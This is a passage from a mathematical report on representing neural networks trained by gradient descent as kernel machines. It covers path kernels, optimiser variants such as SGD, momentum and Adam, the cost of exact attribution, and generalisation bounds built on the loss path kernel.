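| Network and task | Agreement, 10 points | Agreement, 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet9, cats versus dogs | 99.7% | 100% |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 99.8% | 100% |
| One-layer transformer, addition modulo 113 | 74.8% | 100% |

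Matching the predicted class is easier than matching the outputs, so they also computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of output probabilities, which is zero when the sets are identical. With 100 points, it rounded to zero for all three networks. With 10 points, it was 0.885 for the transformer and rounded to zero for the other two.

The transformer probably needs more points because it trained for 1,939 steps, compared with only 20 for the MNIST network, so errors had longer to build up. Its very strong weight decay may also contribute, as may the sudden change late in training, when its accuracy on unseen sums rose from near zero to 100%. Ten points are evidently not a safe default.

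### The telescoping model

Another option is to keep the start-of-step gradients and take small steps. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, start from the identity that the final prediction is the initial prediction plus the change at each step. They then replace each change with its first-order approximation, ∇f(x; θ_s)·(θ_{s+1} − θ_s), and call the result the telescoping model. For plain gradient descent, this model is the same as the start-of-step sum.

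They compare it with a cruder approximation that linearises the network only once, at initialisation:

f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0)·(θ_S − θ_0).

The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance it covers. If training takes S steps of length d in the same direction, a single linearisation has an error proportional to (Sd)², while the errors of S separate linearisations add up to a total proportional to Sd², which is S times smaller. In the small network, a and w₁ both move from 0.5 to 1 during training. The true final value at (1, 0) is 1. A single linearisation predicts 0.75, and the telescoping model predicts 0.938 or 0.994, depending on the learning rate.

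To test the approximation on a real task, Jeffares and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network of width 200 to tell threes from fives, using squared-error loss and 1,000 MNIST images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. They trained for 5,000 steps with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch of examples for each step, and with AdamW, which also rescales the step for each parameter. Then they measured the average absolute difference between the network's predictions and each approximation on 1,000 test images.

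With small learning rates, the telescoping model's error was negligible and orders of magnitude smaller than that of the single linearisation. The same pattern held for SGD with momentum, weight decay or a sigmoid output. The telescoping model's test accuracy was visually indistinguishable from the network's, whereas the single linearisation's accuracy clearly differed later in training. AdamW needed a smaller learning rate than SGD to be approximated equally well, because its rescaling produces larger updates.

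These results seem to conflict with Bell's dissertation, which describes the start-of-step approximations as having "highly unstable approximation error". The learning rate can explain much of the disagreement. Jeffares and colleagues chose steps small enough for the approximation to work. When they repeated an earlier experiment with unusually large initial weights, the approximation was unstable early in training, so they cut the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 and increased it gradually over the first 100 batches. Changing the training is reasonable when the phenomenon being studied survives the change, and they use the telescoping model for such studies, for instance by rewriting predictions as weighted sums of the training labels. The telescoping model is less suitable for explaining a network that someone else has already trained with large steps. The exact path kernel is the better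 choice in that case, provided that the saved parameters exist.

### What the computation costs

The computation required depends on the number of steps S, training examples N, parameters p, queries Q and integration points m. Suppose a network with 50,000 parameters and one output trains for 5,000 full-batch steps on 1,000 examples, and we want exact sums for 1,000 queries using 100 integration points.

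| Item | Amount | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Saved parameter values | (S + 1)p | 250 million, about 1 gigabyte |
| Training gradients | SN | 5 million |
| Query gradients | SmQ | 500 million |
| Inner products | SNQ | 5 billion |

Training the network takes 5 million gradient computations, one per example per step, and the exact sums need about a hundred times as many. Nearly all of these are query gradients computed at the integration points. A single query needs only 500,000 query gradients, so most of the computation then goes to the training gradients. Each training gradient stays the same throughout a step, so it doesn't have to be recomputed at each integration point.

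Much of this work is necessary only for dividing the prediction among training examples. Running the network on the query at every saved state and subtracting consecutive outputs shows how much each step changed the prediction, without any gradients. Dividing that change among parameters or layers requires the query gradients and the displacements θ_{s+1} − θ_s, which are differences between saved parameters. Dividing it among training examples requires a separate gradient for each example, along with the inner products. Ordinary training code doesn't keep these separate gradients because it uses only their sum, so Bell and colleagues recomputed them by reloading each saved state.

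Eichin and colleagues prove that summing the training gradients within a group of examples before taking the inner product gives exactly the group's total contribution. Comparing ten data sources therefore takes ten inner products per step and query, however many examples the sources contain. For classifiers, they also save computation by first multiplying the loss derivatives into the training gradients, which leaves one vector per example instead of one for each class.

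Even so, calculating the scores can take more computation than training. Eichin and colleagues spent less than 5 hours training and retraining their small models on part of an Nvidia A100 processor. Calculating the full set of scores took about 20 hours on a more powerful H200, and the total with debugging and repeated experiments was about 240 hours.

### Larger models

For a large language model, storage becomes a problem before computation does. EuroLLM-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), in roughly 318,000 steps of about 12.6 million tokens each. One copy of the parameters takes 6.8 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, so storing a copy for every step would take about 2 petabytes.

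Leaving out training steps shortens the sum but makes it inexact. Eichin and colleagues tested this on a longer training run of their MNIST network. They ranked the steps by how much each one changed the loss on a separate batch of images, then dropped the least important ones. The sum's predicted classes stayed close to the network's until the researchers had dropped about 40% of the steps, a modest reduction compared with what a large model would need.

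For EuroLLM, they had 37 saved states from the first phase of training. At each one, they drew a new batch of 3,072 text sequences with the same mix of languages as the original batches, ran a single update, and divided the resulting change among the parameters. They did not try to account for everything that happened between these states. They decomposed the loss on an unseen batch instead of a prediction. The derivation allows this because the fundamental theorem of calculus applies to any differentiable function of the network's output. Only the query's gradient changes, and the training gradients stay the same.

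With 100 integration points, decomposing the loss change at each saved state took about 15 minutes on a single H100. The average change was −6.05 × 10⁻⁴, and the scores reproduced the changes with an average error of 4.46 × 10⁻⁸, less than a hundredth of a percent of the average change. This is good evidence that the integration remains accurate in a network of this size. But the test covered 37 simulated updates, each starting from a real saved state, and left out the many real updates in between. The scores therefore do not add up to the trained model's predictions, unlike the scores for the small networks.

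## What changes with mini-batches, momentum and Adam?

Few large networks learn by plain gradient descent on the whole dataset. Most training methods compute each step from a small random batch of examples, and many add momentum or use Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter. We can divide the prediction from one completed run exactly among the examples it used. We can also study the average over all the runs that other random batches could have produced, but the known formulas for it are approximations whose errors depend on the learning rate.

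For one run, the starting point is an identity from the previous section that holds for any training method. Write ∇̄_s f(x) for the query's gradient averaged along the straight line from θ_s to θ_{s+1}. Then

f(x; θ_{s+1}) − f(x; θ_s) = ∇̄_s f(x)·(θ_{s+1} − θ_s).

It remains only to write the displacement θ_{s+1} − θ_s as a sum over training examples.

### Mini-batches

For SGD, with the loss averaged over the batch B_s, Domingos multiplies each example's term by an indicator I_i(s), which is 1 if the batch contains example i and 0 otherwise:

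θ_{s+1} − θ_s = −(η/|B_s|) Σ_i I_i(s) g_i(s) ∇f(x_i; θ_s).

With mini-batches, a training example contributes to the sum only at steps whose batch contains it. The sum stays exact as long as the training record lists the examples in each batch. Domingos expected a similar theorem to hold for other variants of gradient descent but left the proof as an open problem.

The small network f(x) = a(w·x) shows how much the order of the batches can matter. It starts from a = 0.5 and w = (0.5, 1), as before. It trains with η = 0.4 on two examples: A, with input (1, 0) and label 1, and B, with input (0, 1) and label 0.6. Each batch holds one example, and the query is (1, 0).

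If A comes first, its step raises the prediction at the query from 0.25 to 0.4225, a contribution of 0.1725. The prediction at B is now 0.65, which is slightly too high, so the step on B lowers *a* and the prediction at the query falls to 0.4095, a contribution of −0.013. If B comes first, its prediction is still too low, so the step on B raises *a* and contributes +0.020. A then contributes 0.181. B's contribution changes sign only because the batches came in a different order.

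### Momentum

Momentum keeps a decaying total of past batch gradients and moves the parameters along it. If G_s is the gradient of the batch loss at step s, the update is

m_s = βm_{s−1} + G_s, θ_{s+1} = θ_s − ηm_s,

where β is a number between 0 and 1, often 0.9. Since m_s = G_s + βG_{s−1} + β²G_{s−2} + …, example i's share of the change at step s is

−η Σ_{q≤s} β^(s−q) (I_i(q)/|B_q|) g_i(q) ∇̄_s f(x)·∇f(x_i; θ_q).

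The inner product pairs the query's current gradient with a training gradient from an earlier step q, so an example can now affect the prediction at steps whose batches do not contain it. The table shows this for the run in which A comes first. Jeffares and colleagues, who derive the start-of-step version, call this inner product a cross-temporal tangent kernel.

| | Offset | A, step 1 | A, step 2 | B, step 2 | Final prediction |
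|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No momentum | 0.25 | 0.1725 | 0 | −0.0130 | 0.4095 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1725 | 0.1024 | −0.0138 | 0.5111 |

With β = 0.9, the weights on a single gradient add up to 10 over all later steps, and about half of that total comes from the first seven steps. Some versions of momentum, including the one Jeffares and colleagues use, rescale the weights to add up to 1.

Momentum can reinforce an earlier correction or work against it. Jeffares and colleagues point out that the cross-temporal kernel can have the opposite sign from the kernel at the time of the correction, in which case the gradient carried over from that step moves the prediction back. In the small network this could happen at queries such as (1, −1.7), where the tangent kernel with the training point changes sign during training. Jeffares and colleagues also compare momentum with weight decay. Momentum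 adds a fraction of each past correction and weight decay subtracts a fraction, so the two can partly cancel.

With momentum, gradients from before a checkpoint keep moving the parameters after it. A sum that starts at the checkpoint therefore needs an extra term for those gradients, unless the training code reset the momentum to zero at that point.

### Adam

Adam also keeps a running average of each parameter's squared batch gradients. It divides the parameter's momentum by the square root of this average, plus a small constant ε. Call the divisor φ_j for parameter j. Leaving momentum aside, the tangent kernel becomes

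Σ_j (1/φ_j) (∂f(x)/∂θ_j) (∂f(x_i)/∂θ_j),

so parameters with a history of small gradients count for more. As Jeffares and colleagues put it, Adam rescales the relative influence of the features.

With the φ_j taken from the training record, the displacement is still an exact sum of contributions from individual examples. But φ_j depends on every example in the current and earlier batches. This split holds the divisor fixed and attributes to each example only its part of the numerator.

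A single step of the small network shows what this leaves out. Suppose the first step uses both A and B, with Adam's learning rate at 0.1. Adam corrects its averages for having started at zero, so its first step moves every parameter with a nonzero gradient by almost exactly 0.1, whatever the gradient's size. Both a and w₁ rise to 0.6, and the prediction at (1, 0) goes from 0.25 to 0.36. The split assigns 0.098 of this rise to A and 0.012 to B. But without B, a and w₁ would still have risen to 0.6, and the prediction to 0.36. B pushed a upwards, but it also enlarged the divisor for a just enough to cancel that push. Plain gradient descent does not have this problem in a single step. In the previous section, B's share of one step was 0.023, and leaving B out would have reduced the rise by 0.026.

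Another approach is to apply Adam's rule to each example's gradient separately. *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes a software library for tracing model behaviour to training data that can do this. The calculation needs the optimiser's running averages at the step that used the example, so the library does it during training. The separate updates need not add up to the real one, because Adam's rule is not linear in the gradient. In the small network, A alone and B alone would each move a by 0.1, but together they also moved it by only 0.1. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) restores additivity by using a linear approximation of the update.

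Researchers disagree somewhat about how much these refinements matter in practice. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* reports that scores adapted to Adam select better training data for a sentiment-classification task than scores that assume SGD. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), drawing on earlier work on data selection, concludes that the Adam scores are more faithful but the simpler SGD scores keep most of the practical benefit. It also notes that holding the divisor fixed ignores Adam's dependence on past gradients. The weight decay in AdamW, it shows, does not change the ranking of examples at a given step, because its effect on the prediction is the same for every example.

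### The average over random runs

Contributions from one run depend on the luck of its batches, as the reversed order of A and B showed. Guo and colleagues therefore study the expected prediction, the average over all possible sequences of batches. They replace the jagged path of SGD with a random process in continuous time, Z_t, which starts at θ_0 and obeys

dZ_t = −∇L(Z_t) dt + √η Σ(Z_t)^(1/2) dW_t.

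Here L is the mean loss over the whole training set, W_t is Brownian motion (a continuous random walk), and Σ is the covariance matrix of the batch gradient, which measures how batch gradients scatter around the full gradient. For any sufficiently smooth function of the parameters, the average over paths of Z_t differs from the average over SGD runs by at most a constant times η, at every step up to a fixed training time. Mathematicians call this a weak approximation. A single path of Z_t does not follow any particular training run.

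Guo and colleagues define the stochastic gradient kernel as

K̃_{t,τ}(x, x′) = ∇f(x; Z_t)·∇f(x′; Z_τ),

and write K̃_t when the two times are equal. Itô's formula, the chain rule for random processes, then gives

E[f(x; θ_k)] = f(x; θ_0) − E[∫₀^(kη) (1/N) Σ_i K̃_t(x, x_i) g_i(t) dt] + O(η),

where E denotes the average and O(η) an error of at most a constant times η. In words, the expected prediction is the untrained prediction plus every example's kernel-weighted corrections, averaged over the random paths. The indicator has disappeared because each example is equally likely to enter any batch.

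The theorem is little help in understanding the effect of the noise, because random perturbations of size √η change the expected prediction only by an amount of order η, the same order as the theorem's error term. Domingos's formula, evaluated along the noiseless gradient-flow path, therefore estimates the expected prediction with an error of order η.

For the other training methods, a different expression takes the place of K̃_t(x, x_i) g_i(t):

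| Method | Term for example i at time t | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | K̃_t(x, x_i) g_i(t) | O(η) |
| Momentum | (1/η) ∫₀ᵗ e^(−μ(t−τ)) K̃_{t,τ}(x, x_i) g_i(τ) dτ | O(η) |
| RMSprop | K̃ᴾ_t(x, x_i) g_i(t) | O(η) |
| Adam | β₁c₁ ∫₀ᵗ e^(−c₁(t−τ)) K̃ᴾ_{t,τ}(x, x_i) g_i(τ) dτ + (1 − β₁) K̃ᴾ_t(x, x_i) g_i(t) | O(√η) |

RMSprop is Adam without momentum. The rates μ = (1 − β)/η and c₁ = (1 − β₁)/η, where β₁ is Adam's momentum setting, determine how fast the influence of old gradients decays. The superscript P means that the inner product divides each parameter's term by √S_j + ε. S_j is a running average of the squared full gradient plus the variance of the batch gradient, so parameters with noisy gradients contribute less to the inner product. Adam's term also has a start-up factor that approaches 1.

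Three entries differ from the printed theorems, which contain slips. The theorem for momentum omits a factor of 1/η, which makes its term too small by a factor of η when β = 0, where momentum should reduce to SGD. (The paper's continuous-time equations describe a version of momentum in which every gradient has an extra factor of η.) The theorem for RMSprop omits the square root on S_j, though the proof includes it. The theorem for Adam multiplies the last term by a stray c₁.

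The result for Adam is also weaker than it appears in the table. The theorem requires c₁ to grow more slowly than 1/η as the learning rate η shrinks. In practice, β₁ is usually fixed at a value such as 0.9, so c₁ grows as fast as 1/η. Guo and colleagues' estimate of the leftover noise is proportional to √(c₁η), which equals √(1 − β₁) at any learning rate, or about 0.32 when β₁ is 0.9. The true error may be much smaller, but with a fixed β₁ the theorem does not guarantee that the formula becomes accurate as the learning rate shrinks.

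### The curvature term

Finite steps and batch noise both have effects of order η, and a more precise formula has to include them. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) derives such a formula for gradient descent, SGD and momentum, but not for RMSprop or Adam.

For plain gradient descent the correction comes from the curvature of the loss. A finite step keeps the gradient from its starting point. If the loss curves upwards along the way, the gradient shrinks and the step overshoots gradient flow. If the loss curves downwards, the step lags behind. A modified flow accounts for this:

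dθ_t/dt = −∇L(θ_t) − (η/2) H(θ_t)∇L(θ_t),

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Applying the chain rule along this path gives

f(x; θ_T) = f(x; θ_0) − (1/N) Σ_i ∫₀ᵀ K_t(x, x_i) g_i(t) dt − (η/2N) Σ_i ∫₀ᵀ C_t(x, x_i) g_i(t) dt + O(η²),

with C_t(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ_t)ᵀ H(θ_t) ∇f(x′; θ_t). So each example has an additional term, in which the similarity gives more weight to directions where the loss curves strongly. The exact path kernel already includes this effect for a recorded run, without any remainder. The second-order formula shows what the effect depends on.

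Guo and colleagues call C_t a curvature-induced kernel, but it need not be a kernel in the sense of this report. It is positive semi-definite only if the loss does not curve downwards along any combination of the gradients involved, and the loss of a neural network often curves downwards in some directions. The small network has such a direction at the start of training on A alone. The gradient at (1, 0) is 0.5 for both a and w₁, and the loss curves downwards when these two parameters rise together. C_t of the point with itself is therefore −0.125, whereas a kernel of a point with itself cannot be negative.

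Combining the two similarities removes the problem. They share the coefficients −g_i(t), and their weighted sum K_t + (η/2)C_t equals ∇f(x)ᵀ(I + (η/2)H)∇f(x′). This is a valid kernel as long as no eigenvalue of H is below −2/η. For the small network with η = 0.4, the limit is −5, and the lowest eigenvalue at the start is −0.25.

### The noise term

For SGD, the expected prediction has the same path-kernel and curvature terms, averaged over random paths, and a third term for the noise:

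E[f(x; θ_K)] = f(x; θ_0) − (1/N) Σ_i E∫₀ᵀ K_t(x, x_i) g_i(t) dt − (η/2N) Σ_i E∫₀ᵀ C_t(x, x_i) g_i(t) dt + (η/2) E∫₀ᵀ Tr(∇²f(x; Z_t) Σ(Z_t)) dt + O(η²).

Here K is the number of steps taken by time T, ∇²f(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of the query's output with respect to the parameters, and Tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the output curves upwards in some direction, random movement back and forth in that direction raises the average output.

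We can check the noise term on one step of the small network. A step on A alone moves the prediction at (1, 0) to 0.4225, and a step on B alone moves it to 0.27. If SGD picks one of them at random, the expected prediction is 0.34625, whereas a full-batch step on the mean loss gives 0.342125. The difference of 0.004125 is exactly the noise term. The output is a·w₁, so the noise term is η² = 0.16 times the covariance between the random parts of the gradients for a and w₁, which is 0.0258.

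The noise term cannot be written as a sum of coefficients times similarities between the query and the training examples. It can be split into one term per example, since Σ is an average over examples, but each term contains the query's second derivatives and the square of the example's deviation from the mean gradient, so reversing the sign of the deviation would leave the term unchanged. In the small network, A and B deviate from their mean by equal and opposite amounts, so each would account for half of the 0.004125, even though A's gradient is far more relevant than B's at this query.

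However, the expected change in the prediction can be divided entirely among the training examples. SGD picks A half the time, which raises the prediction by exactly 0.1725, and B half the time, which raises it by 0.02. On average, A contributes 0.08625 and B contributes 0.01, which add up to the whole expected rise of 0.09625. The noise term appears because the formula evaluates the query's gradient at single points along a jagged random path instead of averaging it along each step.

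Larger batches reduce the term. For batches drawn without replacement, Σ is proportional to (N − |B|)/(|B|(N − 1)), which is close to 1/|B| for small batches and falls to zero when the batch is the whole dataset.

With momentum, the second-order formula again pairs gradients from different times, and the curvature correction uses the Hessian accumulated between those times. The noise term is much harder to compute because it depends on how noise at one time shifts the parameters at later times.

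### How far a single run strays from the average

Individual runs vary, so even an exact formula for the expected prediction would not match every run. Guo and colleagues also bound the probability that the prediction from Z_t differs from its average by more than a given amount. Their bound allows a deviation proportional to √η, which shrinks roughly as 1/√|B|. When the learning rate is small, √η is much larger than η, so a single run can differ from the average by more than the size of the curvature and noise corrections.

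The bound is of little use for calculating the spread in a real network, because it grows exponentially with the curvature of the loss times the training time. If the curvature can reach 10 and training lasts for T = 2, the exponential factor alone multiplies the bound by more than 100 million.

### Experiments

To test the formula for gradient descent, Guo and colleagues trained a small network with the smooth activation tanh on 20 points from a sum of two sine waves. They used learning rates η from 0.005 to 0.1 and kept the total training time the same. Subtracting the path-kernel term from the change in the prediction left an error proportional to η, and subtracting the curvature term as well left an error proportional to η². The error after both subtractions was also proportional to η² at queries outside the range of the training data, though it was larger there. This is good evidence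 that the curvature term is the right correction for smooth networks of this size.

The evidence for SGD is weaker. It comes from a single query, with 20 runs at each learning rate. The median error grew roughly in proportion to η before the two corrections and followed a trend similar to η² afterwards, with visible scatter. These were errors of individual runs, whereas the theorem concerns their average.

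In another experiment, Guo and colleagues varied the batch size from 4 to 800 while training a tanh network on 800 points from two interlocking half-moons. For each size, they trained the network 20 times from the same initial parameters, with 3,000 steps per run. The standard deviation of the final output across runs fell steadily as the batches grew, and the runs differed most near the boundary between the classes. At 800 the standard deviation was almost zero, as expected, because every batch contained the whole training set. The experiment confirms that small batches make predictions less repeatable, but it does not test the noise term, which describes a shift in the average prediction. Testing that term would require comparing the average over many small-batch runs with a full-batch run.

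In the earlier paper, Guo and colleagues compared plain SGD, momentum, RMSprop and Adam by training classifiers to separate a circle from the disk inside it. They tracked the normalised tangent kernel between the centre of the disk and several other points. With all four methods, similarity to a point of the same class rose close to 1, while similarity to points labelled as the other class fell towards zero or below. The similarities separated fastest with momentum and more slowly with plain SGD, while with RMSprop and Adam they rose and fell during training. These results are for the ordinary tangent kernel, but the formula for RMSprop and Adam uses the rescaled kernel, which could behave differently.

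None of these experiments measures the error of the formulas for momentum, RMSprop or Adam. The theorems also assume that the loss is smooth in the parameters, which excludes ReLU networks, although the earlier paper's image classifiers use ReLU. Guo and colleagues note that their SGD theorem applies within each region of parameter space where the same units stay active. Training may cross the boundaries between regions repeatedly, and they leave that case to future work. The boundaries are a greater problem for the second-order terms, which require second derivatives that do not exist there. The exact division of a single recorded run does not have this limitation.

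## Is the result a kernel machine in the strict sense?

A sum over training examples can be exact without meeting the three conditions for a kernel machine. In Domingos's theorem, the path kernel is a valid kernel, but he concedes that the coefficients and the offset vary with the query. Incudini and colleagues show this dependence by writing them as α_i(x) and α_0(x). Later attempts to restore the strict form mostly move the loss derivative from the coefficients to another part of the expression.

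### The test on the small network

In the earlier run to T = 3, the training example (1, 0) has a coefficient of about 0.191 for the query (0, 1), and the offset is 0.5. For the query (1, 0), the same example has a coefficient of about 0.161, and the offset is 0.25.

No choice of constants makes a kernel machine built from this path kernel and this training point equal to the trained network. At the input (0, 0), both the network's prediction and the path kernel with the training point are zero, so the constant offset must be zero. The coefficient would then have to be 0.993/4.62 = 0.215 to match the network's prediction at (1, 0), but 0.996/2.60 = 0.383 to match it at (0, 1).

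The difficulty remains even if, as Domingos argues, the query enters only through kernels. The prediction depends on the tangent kernel at every moment of training, while the path kernel is only the total of these values. Two queries can have the same path kernel value with a training example and still receive different contributions from it, if the tangent kernel was large early in training for one query and late for the other.

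One can also use the path kernel to train a new model. Incudini and colleagues compute the kernel from a quantum model's training run and then use it to train a support-vector machine, which finds new, constant coefficients. The result is a kernel machine in the strict sense, but its predictions may differ from the quantum model's.

### Absorbing the loss derivative into the kernel

Chen and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on support-vector machines, assume that each example's loss derivative keeps its sign throughout training. Without a penalty on the weights, their formula is

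f(x; θ_T) = f(x; θ_0) + Σ_i a_i ∫₀ᵀ |g_i(t)| K_t(x, x_i) dt,

where a_i is +1 if g_i is negative and −1 if it is positive. The coefficients no longer depend on the query, although the offset still does.

The assumption about signs holds for the logistic loss, whose derivative shrinks as the prediction improves but never crosses zero. The assumption can fail for squared error. Suppose the small network trains on (1, 0) with label 1 and on (0, 1) with label 0.6. The prediction at (0, 1) starts at 0.5, but training on (1, 0) also raises it. It passes 0.6 after about 0.2 units of time, and the loss derivative changes sign.

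Bell and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the new function is not symmetric, for the same reason as Domingos's loss-weighted path kernel. It therefore cannot be an inner product of feature vectors, which has the same value in either order. At the start of training on the two examples, the tangent kernel between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0.5 in either order, but the loss derivatives are −0.75 and −0.1. The weighted value is therefore 0.375 when (1, 0) is the training example and 0.05 when (0, 1) is.

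Bell and colleagues say the function is still positive semi-definite, but this isn't always true. For example, two inputs might have a tangent kernel of 1 with themselves and 0.9 with each other, and weights of 0.01 and 1. With c = (10, −1), the quadratic form, which positive semi-definiteness requires to be non-negative, is 1 − 9.09 + 1 = −7.09.

The 2021 paper itself raises this objection, noting after the theorem that the kernel is valid only when the size of the loss derivative is constant. Its example is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf), with labels y of ±1 and an initial output of zero. The derivative of this loss is −y until the prediction reaches the margin, so early in training every training example has a weight of exactly 1.

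A slightly weaker condition is enough, namely that every loss derivative follows the same time course, so that g_i(t) = c_i h(t) with h never negative. Then h can go into the kernel, and −c_i becomes the coefficient. The resulting kernel, ∫ h(t) K_t(x, x′) dt, is symmetric in its two inputs. With one training example, the condition holds whenever the derivative keeps its sign, which is why the repair works for the small network in its original form. There, the coefficient is 1 for every query, and the kernel values at T = 3 are the contributions, 0.743 and 0.496. With many examples, the condition is unrealistic because networks fit some examples sooner than others.

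The asymmetry matters for theorems about kernel machines, which rely on a feature space, but it does not make any prediction wrong. Chen and colleagues applied such a theorem to their construction to calculate a bound on test error, and that argument holds only where the kernel is valid.

### Counting the log-softmax as part of the network

A classifier usually computes one score z_k for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax, p_k = exp(z_k)/Σ_j exp(z_j). The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. If the scores are the network's outputs, the loss derivative is p_y − 1 for the correct class and p_k for every other class k, so it changes as the network learns.

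Bell and colleagues instead treat the log-softmax as the network's last layer, so the outputs are log-probabilities. The loss is then the negative of the correct class's output. Its derivative is −1 with respect to that output and 0 with respect to the others throughout training, so the coefficients are constant.

The changing error has not disappeared. The parameter gradient of the new output is

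∇log p_y = ∇z_y − Σ_k p_k ∇z_k.

With two classes and a single score z in favour of the correct one, this is (1 − p)∇z, where p is the probability of the correct class. The factor 1 − p was previously the size of the loss derivative and is now part of the training gradient. It is 0.5 when the network is undecided about an example and 0.01 when it classifies the example correctly with 99% confidence. The product of the loss derivative and the training gradient is unchanged, so the training run is also unchanged.

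This relocation avoids the asymmetry in the 2021 construction because the query's output is also a log-probability, so its gradient has a factor of its own. For two inputs and the same class, the tangent kernel is

(1 − p(x))(1 − p(x′)) ∇z(x)·∇z(x′),

which is symmetric. But the kernel now measures something different. An example that resembles the query closely in terms of the scores has almost no similarity to it once the network is confident about either of them.

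With several classes, the kernel has to compare pairs of an input and a class. We pair each training example with its correct class, and the query with the class whose log-probability we want. The proof by Bell and colleagues treats each output as a separate kernel. Taken literally, this would leave out the interactions between classes that their algorithm includes.

Their printed theorem for the reduction to a single kernel machine also contains a slip. It defines the combined kernel with the coefficient inside the sum over steps and then multiplies by the coefficient again. For the summed loss each coefficient is η, so the printed formula would contain η² and, at η = 0.01, would make every contribution 100 times too small. The proof in the appendix has the coefficient only once. With E_s as the exact path kernel for step s, the correct sum is

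log p_k(x; θ_S) = b + η Σ_i Σ_s E_s((x, k), (x_i, y_i)).

The appendix also sets b to 0, but with C classes and a final layer that starts at zero, b is log(1/C).

The theorem requires that initialisation. Bell and colleagues note that with an ordinary random start one could still use a constant b, such as the average initial output on the training data, but the formula would then be inexact. The reduction to one kernel also requires every example to be used in every step. With mini-batches, an example's coefficient is zero at some steps and positive at others, on a schedule that differs between examples. The learning rate can change during training, because all the examples share it.

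### Separate copies of training inputs

Finite steps create another asymmetry, because the exact path kernel averages the query's gradient along each step but not the training example's. Bell and colleagues restore symmetry by giving every input a query copy and a training copy, which have different feature vectors. For the small network's single step with η = 0.4, the input (1, 0) therefore has three similarities to itself: 0.500 between two training copies, 0.575 between a query copy and a training copy, and 0.665 between two query copies.

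On this enlarged set of inputs, the function is an inner product, so it satisfies the definition. But enlarging the inputs this way is so permissive that the 2021 construction would satisfy the definition too. The features of a query copy can be its parameter gradients at every moment of training, and the features of a training copy can be its gradients multiplied by its loss derivative at each moment. The inner product of the two is then ∫ g_i(t) K_t(x, x_i) dt, and every coefficient is −1. This works for any differentiable loss, whatever the signs of the derivatives, and a similar choice works for finite steps and mini-batches.

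If training inputs and new inputs are treated as separate copies and the initial output is constant, every network trained by gradient descent technically meets the definition of a kernel machine. However, a training input then no longer has the same features as an identical new input, so the kernel doesn't simply measure how similar two inputs are. In Bell and colleagues' kernel, the two copies are nearly the same when the training steps are small, so separating them matters much less.

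### The loss path kernel

The asymmetry also disappears if the query has a loss derivative of its own. In 2023, Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *Analyzing Generalization of Neural Networks through Loss Path Kernels*, applied the chain rule to the query's loss instead of its prediction. Write z = (x, y) for an input with its label and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on it. Under gradient flow on the mean loss,

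dℓ(z; θ_t)/dt = −(1/N) Σ_i ∇ℓ(z; θ_t)·∇ℓ(z_i; θ_t).

Integrating gives

ℓ(z; θ_T) = ℓ(z; θ_0) − (1/N) Σ_i M(z, z_i), where M(z, z′) = ∫₀ᵀ ∇ℓ(z; θ_t)·∇ℓ(z′; θ_t) dt.

M is the loss path kernel. Since ∇ℓ(z; θ_t) is the loss derivative g(z) times the gradient of the prediction, the integrand is g(z)g(z′)K_t(x, x′), which is symmetric in z and z′. Every coefficient is −1/N, and this requires no assumption about signs.

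In the small network, suppose the query (0, 1) has label 1. Its loss starts at 0.125 and ends close to 0, and its loss path kernel with the training example is 0.125 at T = 3. If the query's label is 0 instead, the kernel is −0.371 and the loss rises to 0.496. The kernel therefore depends on the query's label, which is unknown at prediction time.

The offset is the untrained network's loss on the query, so it also varies with the query. The 2023 paper calls the result a "general kernel machine", in which the offset can be any function of the query.

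When the label of x is missing, one can compute the loss for several trial labels. For half the squared error, two labels are enough to determine the prediction, because f(x) = ½ + ℓ(x, 0) − ℓ(x, 1). But subtracting the two kernels turns each example's term back into ∫ g_i(t) K_t(x, x_i) dt, Domingos's loss-weighted path kernel, which is not symmetric.

Cross-entropy works better because the loss for trial label k is −log p_k(x), so trying every label gives all the class probabilities directly. The loss path kernel is the same function that the log-softmax construction produces in the limit of small steps. If the final layer starts at zero, the initial loss is log C for every input and label, which makes the offset constant. So a classifier trained by full-batch gradient flow from this initialization is a kernel machine in the strict sense, without separate copies, as long as its kernel compares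 input–label pairs.

### Bounds on the generalisation gap

The main use of the loss path kernel has been to bound the generalisation gap, the difference between the expected loss on new data and the training loss. Classical theory bounds the gap through the Rademacher complexity of a set of functions, which measures how well the best function in the set can match random signs attached to the training points. For kernel machines with a fixed kernel K and a weight vector of length at most B in feature space, this complexity is at most

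(B/N) √(Σ_i K(x_i, x_i)).

The loss path kernel depends on the training set, so the set of functions has to cover the kernels that other training sets would have produced. The 2023 bound uses the largest and smallest values over all these kernels. To estimate these values for a two-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images of ones and sevens, Chen and colleagues trained it on up to 100 further datasets. They obtained a bound of 0.03, compared with 1.44 from the theory of very wide networks and 140.7 from a bound based on the size of the weights. The two larger bounds are useless because the theory assumes a loss between 0 and 1. The 0.03 figure estimates the bound without guaranteeing it, because it relies on a finite sample of datasets.

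Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, removed the need for other datasets. They proved that replacing one training example changes the path of gradient flow only a little if training is not too long, so kernels from different training sets stay close together. The main term of their bound is

Γ = (2/N) √(L(θ_0) − L(θ_T)) √(Σ_i ∫₀ᵀ ‖∇ℓ(z_i; θ_t)‖² dt),

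where L is the mean training loss. The first root plays the part of B. It is the average of M over all pairs of training examples, under a square root, and this average equals the total drop in training loss because gradient flow lowers L at the rate ‖∇L‖². The second root contains the kernel of each example with itself. Examples with large loss gradients for much of training therefore raise the bound, and fast convergence keeps it low.

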